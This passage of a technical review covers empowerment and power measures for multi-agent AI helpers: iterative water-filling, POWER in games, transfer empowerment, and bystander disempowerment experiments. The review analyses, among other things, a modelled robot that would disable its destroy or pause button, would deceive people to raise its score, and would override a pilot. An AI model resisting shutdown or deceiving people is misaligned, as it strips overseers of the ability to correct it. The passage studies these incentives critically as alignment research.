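where S is the strength of its own effect on the variable, N is its sensor noise and I is the disturbance from other agents. If S is 3 and N is 1, an undisturbed agent has 1 bit. A disturbance of 2 halves that to 0.5 bits.

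With many variables, each agent has to decide how to divide a limited budget of action strength among them, and its best division depends on everyone else's. The researchers solve this with iterative water-filling:

1. Estimate how a small change in each agent's actions would alter every agent's later state.
2. Give each agent a starting division of its budget.
3. For one agent, add the disturbance from all the others to its own sensor noise.
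4. Redivide that agent's budget, favouring the directions in which its actions stand out most from the noise. This is the water-filling step, because the budget fills the least noisy directions first, as water fills the lowest parts of a basin.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each agent in turn until the divisions stop changing.

When each agent maximises its own empowerment, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own capacity at the next moment.

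To calculate capacity, the method treats the other agents as sources of random disturbance that use their whole budgets, but to choose an action, it assumes that they do nothing. Real partners behave in neither way, so the scores are approximate even if the physics is modelled correctly.

The first test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent controlled its own hinge, sensed only its own angle, and maximised its empowerment, calculated over the next 1.3 seconds. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position together. Neither reached it when their maximum torque was below about 0.5 in the simulation's units, though a weak agent could with a partner that worked to empower it.

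The paper describes the outcome as cooperation when the two agents are similarly strong. Both agents had high capacity in that case, but generally less than a dominant agent had when the strengths were very unequal. Since neither agent gave any weight to the other's score, the cooperation depended on their strengths being similar, and giving one of them a stronger motor could end it.

The second test was a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards their neighbours' average direction. Each agent could also adjust its own turning, and its sensor registered only its own heading. An order parameter measured alignment, from 0 when the headings cancelled out to 1 when every agent headed the same way. Without empowerment maximisation, the order parameter approached 1.0 and average capacity fell steadily, because an agent in an aligned flock has little control over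 its heading. When each agent maximised its own capacity, the order parameter stayed near 0 and capacity remained much higher.

The flock was still organised. The agents started with random headings, formed thin strands and then settled into two streams moving in opposite directions. No agent aimed for this, and agents far apart had almost no direct effect on each other. The average influence between agents was about 700 times as great in the nearest of four distance ranges as in the next.

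Whether agents that each maximise their own empowerment align or split depends on their sensors. In 2019, Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner simulated agents that each maximised the number of different views they could reach, a goal close to capacity empowerment. These agents stayed together and flew in the same direction.

### POWER in games

POWER, the average optimal reward over many reward functions, runs into the same problem as capacity when several agents act. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend it to games. (The names are the usernames of Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner.) Each player i has a randomly drawn type t_i, which determines its reward function, and a strategy for choosing actions. If σ is the full list of strategies, then

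POWER(i, σ) = E[max f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)],

where the maximum is over player i's actions a_i, the average is over its types, and f_i is its expected reward when everyone else follows their part of σ. POWER is therefore the reward a player could expect by responding perfectly to what the others already do.

Their theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, because each player's best possible reward is at least the reward it actually expects, and those expected rewards add up to c. The total is exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already responding as well as possible to the others.

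Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 point if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 point if they don't. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of ½, and the total is 1. If both always show heads, Ann wins every time and has a POWER of 1. Ben could win every time by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. As with the staircase lamp, the total includes control that the players can't both exercise at once.

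Adam Shimi first commented that the theorem seemed obvious, because someone who plays better leaves less for the others. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant and was surprised when it wasn't. When Shimi reread the post, he realised he had missed that POWER measures how well a player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, not whether the player will win. This made him somewhat more enthusiastic about the definition.

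Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the implication that players have more total power when they all play badly. He suggested measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner answered that this would make a varying quantity look constant, and that mistakes create opportunities for others. The coin game supports both of them. When both players always show heads, Ben has an opportunity that he lacks against a random opponent. But total POWER is a poor guide to how well a group is doing, because it rises from 1 to 2 here while the players still share 1 point.

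midco and TurnTrout also propose a broader principle, power-scarcity, by which one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They proved it only for constant-sum games, and a follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, still treats the general relationship as a hypothesis. At the other extreme, they suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as possible. That needs a further condition. If Ann and Ben both want their two-person table raised but neither is lifting, each has a POWER of zero, even though their goals are the same and this is a Nash equilibrium.

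### Transfer empowerment

The measures above treat other agents mainly as obstacles or background. An older line of work measured one agent's influence on another directly, under the name transfer empowerment. In the version that *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) used for computer-game characters, it is the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor readings. In 2020, van der Heiden and colleagues replaced the sensor readings with actions:

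E(k→j) = max I(A_k ; A_j′ | s),

where A_k is agent k's action in state s, A_j′ is agent j's next action, and the maximum is over the ways k might choose. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) kept this definition.

Agents that train together often learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners and fail when that behaviour changes. To correct this, Van der Heiden and colleagues rewarded agent j for being easy for agent k to influence, in addition to a reward for the task. A related method from 2019, social influence, used the mutual information between the agents' actual actions, so agents had to keep varying their behaviour to score well. When the reward uses capacity instead, k can settle on one good action, provided j would respond if k did something else.

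In their main test, a speaker sent symbols to guide a listener to one of several landmarks. With three landmarks and three symbols, transfer empowerment made no real difference. The listener reached the target in 91.1% of episodes, compared with 92.0% for MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together. The harder version had six landmarks, only five symbols and obstacles that the listener couldn't see:

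| Training method | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Social influence | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment | 61.1% | 31.1% |

In another task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Transfer empowerment raised the success rate from 80.5% to 89.9%. Joint empowerment, the group's combined capacity, raised it to 95.9% and cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%. The tables don't show how much the results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

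The method depends on the agents' shared reward for completing the task, because a listener that always turned right when the speaker signalled "left" would have as much transfer empowerment as one that turned left.

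## What happens when an agent acts to empower others?

A helper's behaviour depends on which measure it maximises, how it estimates that measure and whose empowerment it counts. When a helper does harm, any of these choices could be the cause.

### Coupled empowerment

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, proposed a way to control the characters that accompany players in computer games. Programmers usually script these companions, and the scripts can fail when the game world changes. Under coupled empowerment maximisation, the companion instead takes the action with the highest expected value of

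0.5 E_P + 0.3 E_T + 0.2 E_C.

E_P is the player's capacity empowerment, E_C is the companion's, and E_T is the companion's transfer empowerment over the player's sensor. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment and used a lookahead of two actions.

The companion was tested in a simple dungeon game where characters can move, shoot or wait. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy as long as it gave any positive weight to the player's empowerment. It also followed the player through a narrow corridor, even though its own empowerment was low there, because it had more influence on the player from close by. In another scene, where enemies threatened both of them, the companion dodged first and then rescued the player if the player would only be wounded, but sacrificed itself if the player was one hit from death.

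At first, the companion ignored wounds unless it looked far enough ahead to foresee the player's death, because in most games a wounded character can still do everything a healthy one can. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell, so that at half health they succeed half the time. The companion also avoided the player's line of fire, because it assumed the player was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. They fixed this by making the companion ignore player actions that would probably kill it.

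Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the companion's behaviour by watching it in scenes they had designed, without human players. They describe the companion as guided by the player's goals, but the formula contains only the player's options, so a player who wanted to lose would get the same protection.

### Pendulums and flocks

Unlike the companion, which gives some weight to itself, the helper tested in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives itself none. In the experiment with two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, the right-hand agent now maximised the left-hand agent's capacity, while the left-hand agent still maximised its own. The left pendulum then reached the upright position across a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not with a selfish partner. When the helper's motor was stronger, the left pendulum could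 reach upright with a weaker motor of its own.

In another simulation, 99 agents in a flock of 100 worked to empower a single leader. The leader's capacity rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the helpers, which all lined up with one another. They gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. Maximising one agent's empowerment can therefore leave the rest worse off, even when every agent except the leader is trying to help.

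### The bystander experiments

In a home or a hospital, a helper may also affect people it isn't trying to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) places an assistant in small grid worlds with a bystander and the user it is supposed to help. Both people have to reach a star, and in some grids they have to touch a key first. They aren't competing, since both can stand on the star at once. Only the assistant can move the boxes that block parts of the grid. It doesn't know either person's goal.

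Yang and colleagues trained assistants with four different scores. Each score came from simulations in which the user moved at random:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Mutual information between the user's actions and later states |
| AvE proxy | Variance of the user's final states |
| Discrete choice | Number of different final states |
| Entropic choice | Entropy of the final states |

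Only the empowerment score requires the user to have any control. If a conveyor belt dropped the user in one of 16 cells at random, entropic choice would be 4 bits, but the empowerment score would be zero. Yet in a grid with a narrow hallway, assistants trained with each of the four scores blocked the hallway with a box, which helped the user and shut out the bystander.

These first grids were built by hand. For a later version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the researchers generated 400 random layouts of 5 × 5 cells. They count a bystander as disempowered if

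J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant) > 0,

where J_B is the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time with later moments discounted. The reference assistant acts at random. They also trained a second kind of assistant, which pursued the user's goal instead of the user's empowerment. The table shows how often each kind disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts per row:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
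|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two kinds of assistant could be due to chance in the top two rows, but they are too large for that in the bottom two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. The empowerment score is calculated as if the bystander moves at random, which may have removed the incentive to freeze them.

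The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user approached. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there.

The last case counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. This bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant. Using a random assistant as the reference also makes the standard easier to meet in the bottom row, because a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too. The percentages don't estimate how often such harm would occur in a real home, because the program that generated the layouts boxed the user in and tried to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's path.

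Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. Suppose some actions help the user and each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. If the trained assistant takes η more of these actions than the reference assistant, and everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε in total, the bystander loses at least ηδ − ε. For example, if ten extra actions each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits and the offsetting gains are at most 0.5 bits, the loss is at least 1.5 bits. The theorem mostly just adds up gains and losses, and applying it requires knowing how the assistant behaves.

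### Counting the bystander as well

A conference abstract by the same researchers, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), announced extensions that would let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later experiments compared an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment with one that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's. In the 106 of 110 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, maximising the sum often raised the bystander's empowerment. It also significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's.

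Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because an assistant can't clear two paths at once. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

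### Measure, estimate or beneficiary?

The bystander experiments mainly show a problem with the choice of beneficiary. The goal-pursuing assistant doesn't use an empowerment measure, yet it disempowered the bystander at least as often as assistants that do in all four conditions. Even an exact measure of the user's empowerment would give the bystander no weight.

The estimate is crude, however. In the later version, it measures how much a person's first move reveals about their position three steps later if everyone moves at random afterward. On an endless grid with five possible moves, this gives 0.71 bits, whereas three-step capacity is 4.64 bits. The estimate is a lower bound on capacity. Yang and colleagues call it a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it can be higher than effective empowerment, since a user who always walks straight to the same goal has no effective empowerment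 but a positive estimate.

A better estimate of empowerment might change which harms occur, for example by changing how often the assistant freezes people. It probably wouldn't remove the harm, because assistants using four different scores all blocked the same hallway, and the bystander lost reward as well as estimated empowerment. By contrast, the game companion ignored wounds and acted as if it feared the player because its estimate was faulty. A longer lookahead and a better model of the player would have corrected this.

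Unlike either set of experiments, the toggle board isolates a fault in the measure itself, because it has only one human and its scores are exact. A robot that maximised that human's capacity would let the switches work and keep every door locked.

### A helper that maximises goal power

In theory, Heitzig and Potham's robot avoids both the toggle-board problem and the neglect of bystanders, because it maximises goal power and its population formula counts every human. Their 2025 simulation tests little of this, because it has only one human, stuck behind a locked door in a small grid world. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

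Heitzig and Potham present this as a proof of concept. It doesn't distinguish their measure from capacity, because opening the door also increases the number of cells the human can reach. A capacity maximiser that looked far enough ahead would have the same reason to fetch the key.

Their other predictions come from calculations in toy models or from informal argument. Suppose a person wants a robot to do task A or task B but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The robot can require several matching presses in a row and start again whenever two presses differ. With k presses, the person's capability for each task is

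C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)],

where ε is the error rate and γ is the person's discount factor. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Matching presses required | Chance of getting the right task | Goal power (exponent 2) | Capacity, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.89 | 1 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.88 | 1 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. Requiring a third press would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. Heitzig and Potham point out that a capacity maximiser has no reason to ask, because a mistaken press controls the robot just as effectively as a correct one. A capacity maximiser that discounted delays would obey immediately.

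In the earlier calculation, from 2025, the robot would ask twice. That calculation didn't discount the first round of presses, which made the loss from an extra question look smaller. Both calculations assume that the robot cares only about the person's present power. A robot that also cared about later power would ask more often, because the person keeps the choice for as long as the robot waits. A very patient robot might therefore put off obeying for longer than the person would like.

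### Commitments and beliefs

Goal power also gives the robot a reason to be predictable. For a single, perfectly rational person, Heitzig and Potham prove that a fully maximising robot never loses by committing to the policy it would follow anyway. The commitment doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but the person can now plan around it, so none of their capabilities falls. A capacity maximiser has no such incentive, because capacity doesn't depend on what the person believes.

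Their proposition also states that no other commitment would be better, but their example of a robot with two buttons contradicts this. At exponent 2, the person has −1 bit of goal power if the robot obeys unlabelled buttons and 0 bits if it does task A whatever they press, so the robot's best policy without a commitment is to always do task A. Committing to that policy still gives 0 bits, while labelling the buttons and committing to obey them gives 1 bit.

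A less welcome implication of the same example is that, if the robot couldn't label the buttons, it would rather choose a task itself than obey a person who was guessing. A capacity maximiser would obey, because the person has 1 bit of capacity even with unlabelled buttons, and none if the robot chooses the task.

Because goal power depends on how people behave, the robot may also gain by misleading them. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people each have one goal and can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector always succeeds and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

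When both people predict each other correctly, one defects and the other cooperates. But if each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the population score is −1.83 bits with the false beliefs and −3.32 with the true ones, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about one another and how they are likely to behave.

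Other predictions remain hypotheses. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms, since people attain their goals more easily when everyone drives on the same side of the road. They say a simple capacity maximiser would ignore norms. That seems doubtful for driving. A fatal collision reduces a person's capacity to zero, so a capacity maximiser that could predict where people drive would also have a reason to avoid them.

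### Would the robot let people switch it off?

In Heitzig and Potham's model of this question, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. Each working button gives the person another choice, which adds 1 bit of power. The person has d more bits of power while the robot is running than while it is paused or destroyed. At each step, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

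Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It will leave the pause button working unless p, q or d is too large. Their proposition gives the person's power in bits, but the formulas in the proof treat the same figures as numbers of goals. If one repeats the calculation in bits, with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to having both buttons disabled only when

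γ_r p (2^d − 1) < 1.

This makes the robot much less willing to be paused. A capacity maximiser that simply adds up the person's discounted bits would face a similar choice, but its condition is γ_r p d < 1. With γ_r = 0.99, the limits are:

| Chance of a pause at each step | Goal-power robot allows pausing if its help is worth less than | Capacity maximiser allows it below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 bits | 10 bits |
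| 1% | 6.7 bits | 101 bits |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 1,010 bits |

The difference comes from how the robots combine power over time, not from goal power itself. Heitzig and Potham's formula penalises periods of low power heavily, so each pause lowers the robot's score more. If their robot added up goal power without that penalty, it would have the same limits as the capacity maximiser.

The model also assumes that the robot's help really is worth d bits and that the person pauses it at random. People usually want a pause button in case the robot is doing harm without recognising it. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would overestimate d, so it would be more likely to disable the button when people most needed it.

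## Do agents need a shared measure to cooperate?

Agents that use different empowerment measures can still cooperate if each knows enough about what the other values. Two agents might use the same measure, knowingly use different ones, or know only that certain changes count as gains for both. An exchange between two owners of drinks machines shows what is possible in each case.

### An exchange of gifts

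In this hypothetical example, Ann judges every change by capacity empowerment and Ben by goal power. Each owns a drinks machine with reliable buttons for tea and coffee. Every morning, each can fit the other's machine with either six coloured lamps (change X) or soup and hot chocolate (change Y), which last one day. The lamps are worth 2 bits to Ann and nothing to Ben, and the extra drinks are worth 1 bit to either of them. Each gift lowers the giver's own measure by 0.5 bits.

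| What they give | Ann's net gain (capacity) | Ben's net gain (goal power) |
|---|---|---|
| What each would want: Ann gives lamps, Ben gives drinks | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| What the other values most: Ann gives drinks, Ben gives lamps | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Both give drinks | +0.5 | +0.5 |

If Ann and Ben each give the other what they would want for themselves, Ben loses half a bit a day and withdraws, so Ann loses her gain. His withdrawal looks unreasonable to her because, by her measure, she was giving him 2 bits a day and getting 1 in return.

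If they know each other's measures, each can give what the other values most, and both gain. If they share a measure, they don't need this knowledge, because each can give what he or she would like to receive. They would exchange lamps and gain 1.5 bits each if both used capacity, or exchange drinks and gain 0.5 bits each if both used goal power.

Ann and Ben need to know less if they both give drinks. They need to know only that the drinks are worth more than half a bit to each of them, and they don't need each other's formulas. The containment theorem doesn't establish that the drinks are worth this much. It implies that the lamps aren't a loss under any monotone measure, but the gain could still be zero, and a gift has to add more than the giver loses by making it.

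They could also let the recipient choose. Ben would pick the drinks and Ann the lamps, so they would reach the best exchange without learning anything about each other's measures. This doesn't work when a helper has to act before it can ask, or when the recipient can't judge the options.

Even if Ann and Ben know what each other values, either could take a gift and give nothing back. Suppose that anyone who cheats once never receives another gift. In the best exchange, Ann would save 0.5 bits today by cheating and lose 1.5 bits on every later day. She has no reason to cheat if the chance of another day is always at least 25%. Ben gains less from each exchange, so he needs a chance of at least 50%.

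### When different measures create a gain

Two agents with the same measure could also have gained from that exchange, but some trades are possible only because the measures differ. Suppose there is only one drinks kit and one lamp kit, and each owner can install either kit in their own machine at no cost. Ann has the drinks kit, which is worth 1 bit to her, and Ben has the lamp kit, which is worth nothing to him. If they swap, Ann has 2 bits and Ben has 1, so each gains a bit.

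If both used capacity, Ben would refuse to swap, because he would drop from 2 bits to 1. If both used goal power, Ann would refuse, because she would drop from 1 bit to 0.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about morality in 2015. As Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi summarise it in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), agents with different moral goals may make the whole population better off by interacting, much as traders do.

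### Bargaining without a common unit

Ann and Ben may still disagree about how to divide the gains. Suppose Ann gives drinks every day, but Ben skips a fraction t of the days when he should give lamps. Ann then averages 1.5 − 2t bits a day and Ben averages 0.5 + 0.5t.

John Nash proposed a way to choose between such deals in 1950. One multiplies the two agents' gains over having no deal and picks the deal with the largest product. Here the product is

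(1.5 − 2t)(0.5 + 0.5t),

which is largest at t = 0, where it equals 0.75. Nash's rule therefore has Ben give lamps every day.

Nash's rule doesn't require anyone to decide how many bits of capacity equal a bit of goal power. If Ben counted his gains in hundredths of a bit, every product would be 100 times as large, and the same deal would still have the largest. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: no other deal is better for one agent than the chosen deal without being worse for the other, the rule treats the agents alike, changing the units doesn't change which deal is chosen, and neither does removing deals that weren't chosen.

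Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare it with three other rules. Applied to Ann and Ben, the four rules give:

| Rule | Days Ben skips | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Do units matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: gains in proportion to the most each could get | 17% | 1.17 | 0.58 | No |
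| Utilitarian: largest sum | 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Egalitarian: largest minimum gain | 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

Two of the rules need no common unit, but they recommend different deals, so Ann and Ben still have something to argue about.

Nash's rule also assumes that each agent ranks uncertain or alternating deals by their average score, which an agent with an empowerment measure need not do. Goal power is minus infinity for someone who can't attain any goal, so any escape from that state is an infinite gain, and the product of gains can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. Nash's rule can't be applied to agents that use only subsumption, because they have no scores to multiply.

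### When a joint objective needs one

A helper that serves both Ann and Ben has to combine their interests into one objective. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what this objective must look like under two assumptions. Ann, Ben and the helper each rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the helper is indifferent between two prospects whenever Ann and Ben both are. The helper's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant:

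W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B + c.

The proof starts from the helper's indifference, which implies that its utility depends only on Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two prospects averages all three utilities. Only weighted sums plus a constant preserve every such average.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose one bit of goal power for Ben counts as much as k bits of capacity for Ann. If k is between 0.5 and 4, the weighted sum is largest when each gives what the other values most. If k is below 0.5, the helper would have Ben give lamps and get nothing back, and if k is above 4, it would have Ann give drinks and get nothing back. Nash's rule avoids these one-sided results because it never leaves either agent worse off than without a deal.

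A joint objective therefore needs some comparison between the agents, but it may not need an exact one. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed partial comparability, which accepts a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if the ranking holds for every weight in the range. If everyone agrees that k is between 1 and 3, the two-way exchange is best whatever the exact value. If the range is 1 to 10, the helper can't rank the two-way exchange against having only Ann give. With no limits on k, the helper can only recommend options that benefit one agent without harming the other.

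Heitzig and Potham compare people by scoring each person's chances of attaining goals on a scale from 0 to 1. When their parameters for swings over time and for risk are both 1, their robot minimises the expected total of everyone's penalties, with later penalties discounted. This is Harsanyi's form with equal weights, where each person's utility is minus their penalty. But such a robot would judge Ann by her goal power, although she judges herself by capacity. If it could add only one kit to her machine, it would choose the drinks kit, although she wants the lamp kit.

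### Experiments with different objectives

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents follow different rules for dividing gains. In one game, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The utilitarian rule favours Bach, the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, and Nash's rule favours tossing a coin that both can see.

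In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, pairs of these agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different rules.

The agents had full information about each other's rewards, so they didn't fail because they misunderstood what the other wanted. Some agents also punished a partner that followed a different fair rule, treating it as a cheat. Ann and Ben could have the same problem. If Ann follows Nash's rule and Ben follows the egalitarian rule, she expects lamps every day but he skips two days in five, so she may conclude that he is cheating.

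Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again at random from its own set. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts several rules ends up following its partner's rule if the partner accepts only one of them. If Ann accepted both rules and Ben only the egalitarian one, she would get 0.7 bits a day instead of 1.5.

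In other experiments, agents had different rewards. In a 2024 paper, Tennant and colleagues put 16 learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents chose their partners. The nine kinds of reward included the agent's own payoff, the total payoff, equality and aggression. In each population, eight agents shared one kind of reward, and the other eight agents each had a different one of the remaining eight kinds. Some of the moral rewards led selfish agents to cooperate more.

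*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) pairs such agents in three games. One kind of agent gets a reward of 5 whenever it cooperates. If it always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its selfish partner always defects, each gets the highest reward it can by its own measure, although the game gives the cooperator 1 point and the defector 4. An observer who checked only whether each agent met its own objective would miss the exploitation.

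Differences among a group's members can help or hurt the group, depending on the task. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) compares groups whose members care equally about others' rewards with groups whose members care to different degrees. In a game called Cleanup, mixed groups with a high average level of concern earned the most in total. In another game, HarvestPatch, uniform groups earned the most in total, although mixed groups had the higher median return.

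None of these experiments varied the empowerment measure. No published experiment seems to have paired agents that use different empowerment measures to test whether they cooperate. The closest results, from Stastny and colleagues, suggest that agreeing on how to divide gains may matter as much as knowing each other's measures.

### What a shared measure would make easier

A shared measure would let agents check whether an exchange is still worthwhile for both sides. Ann could use the machine and Ben's list of goals to calculate what her gift was worth to him, without relying on his word. She could also foresee that he would withdraw from a bad exchange. Ben can tell that he is losing without a shared measure, but Ann may need one to notice his loss before he withdraws.

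A shared measure would also make harm easier to detect. Suppose Ann replaces Ben's coffee with three lamps, which raises his capacity but lowers his goal power. Judging by capacity, she could believe in good faith that she had helped him. If both used goal power, she would see the loss herself.

An agent can also guard against harm without a shared measure. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) define one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's expected reward by acting against it for a single step. Each agent then maximises its reward from the task minus λ times the power others have over it.

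In the simplest game, two agents get 3 points each if both choose X, but an agent that chooses X gets nothing if the other chooses Z. Choosing Y guarantees 2 points whatever the other does. The value of X is 3 points minus λ times the possible loss of 3, or 3 − 3λ, so the agent should choose Y when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium exists for any λ. Nash's standard theorem doesn't apply directly, because an agent's penalty depends on everyone's strategy. They construct a second game in which an adversary sometimes takes control of one agent for a step. Nash's theorem applies to that game, whose equilibria correspond to those of the original problem. In experiments based on the cooking game Overcooked, their training methods reduced the agents' power over one another and avoided catastrophic results when one agent misbehaved.

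Each agent's exposure is in units of its own reward, so the agents don't need a common unit. But a third party looking for harm has to know what each agent values or apply a measure that all of them accept.

Auditors who want to compare several AI services have a similar need. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring how often users attain their goals and how often they would do so by chance. Both figures depend on the list of goals and on where one interaction ends and the next begins, so two services that define these differently can't be compared fairly. With common definitions, the figures can be precise. If users succeed in 80% of 10,000 independent interactions, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. For some kinds of goals, software can also check whether a recorded interaction fulfilled them.

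Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound, the satisfaction floor, from these two figures. Listing every goal twice raises goal power by 1 bit but doesn't change the floor, because it doubles both the number of goals and the average number that an interaction fulfils. Adding many versions of only the easiest goals would still inflate the success rate.

A shared measure would be most useful for delegation. If Ann and Ben both judged themselves by goal power over comparable lists of goals, a helper working for both could use the measure they already accept. The helper would still have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain.

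### Do long-term agents converge on empowerment?

A more ambitious argument is that agents with long enough horizons will value the same thing anyway. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it usually has to survive, learn and gather resources first. The further ahead it plans, the more its early choices serve these general aims. Defenders of this view conclude that empowerment is a good approximation of almost anyone's long-term interests. A helper could then maximise people's long-term empowerment and would need to learn only their short-term wishes.

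Suppose Ann wants a boat and Ben wants a private library. Their savings grow by 5% a year, and each values a purchase in proportion to the amount spent. If a purchase next year counts for γ times as much as the same purchase now, waiting a year multiplies the value of what they can buy by 1.05γ. Both should save whenever γ is above about 0.952, even though they want different things.

In the same calculation, with γ = 0.96, waiting another year always increases the value by 0.8%, so neither agent ever buys anything. If they must spend the money within 30 years, they behave identically until the deadline, when one buys a boat and the other a library. A helper that maximised their future options would oppose both purchases, because it would ignore what each agent wants the money for.

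In a 2020 experiment with the game Lunar Lander, an assistant that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing. Defenders of empowerment reply that the assistant looked only a short way ahead, and that a longer horizon would favour landing because a craft with limited fuel has to land eventually. That may be right for the lander, but a longer horizon doesn't solve the problem for a protester who chains herself to a tree. She gives up options on purpose, and a helper that freed her would defeat the protest.

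Defenders suggest using learned preferences for such short-term choices and empowerment for the rest. Someone then has to decide where the short term ends. A helper with too short a horizon may sacrifice the person's future, while one with too long a horizon may never let them give up any options.

Critics also worry that the helper would try to change what people want, since someone who wanted only power would never use up their options. Defenders answer that the helper has no reason to, because empowerment helps people achieve whatever goals they have. In the savings example, this answer works until the deadline, when Ann would keep more options if she no longer wanted the boat.

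Even if long-term agents did converge, they wouldn't necessarily cooperate. Two agents that want the same scarce resource have more reason to fight over it, as with the bathroom that holds only one person. Convergence also wouldn't settle which formula they should use. A longer horizon makes the lamps useful to Ben only if they help him attain something later.

### What could go wrong with a shared measure?

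Agents that use the same measure also share its mistakes. Two agents that used capacity would overlook a secret swap of the tea and coffee buttons. If one used goal power instead, it would notice the loss, and the disagreement would give both agents a reason to investigate.

Suppose two agents use the same measure and miss one harmful change in five. They both miss the same changes. If they use different measures with the same error rate but independent errors, only one harmful change in 25 is missed by both agents. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because different formulas can rely on the same faulty model of the world.

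Letting each agent veto changes that reduce empowerment by its own measure would prevent more harm, but it would also block some improvements. For example, an agent that measured empowerment by capacity would veto a shorter menu even for an error-prone person who would gain goal power from it.

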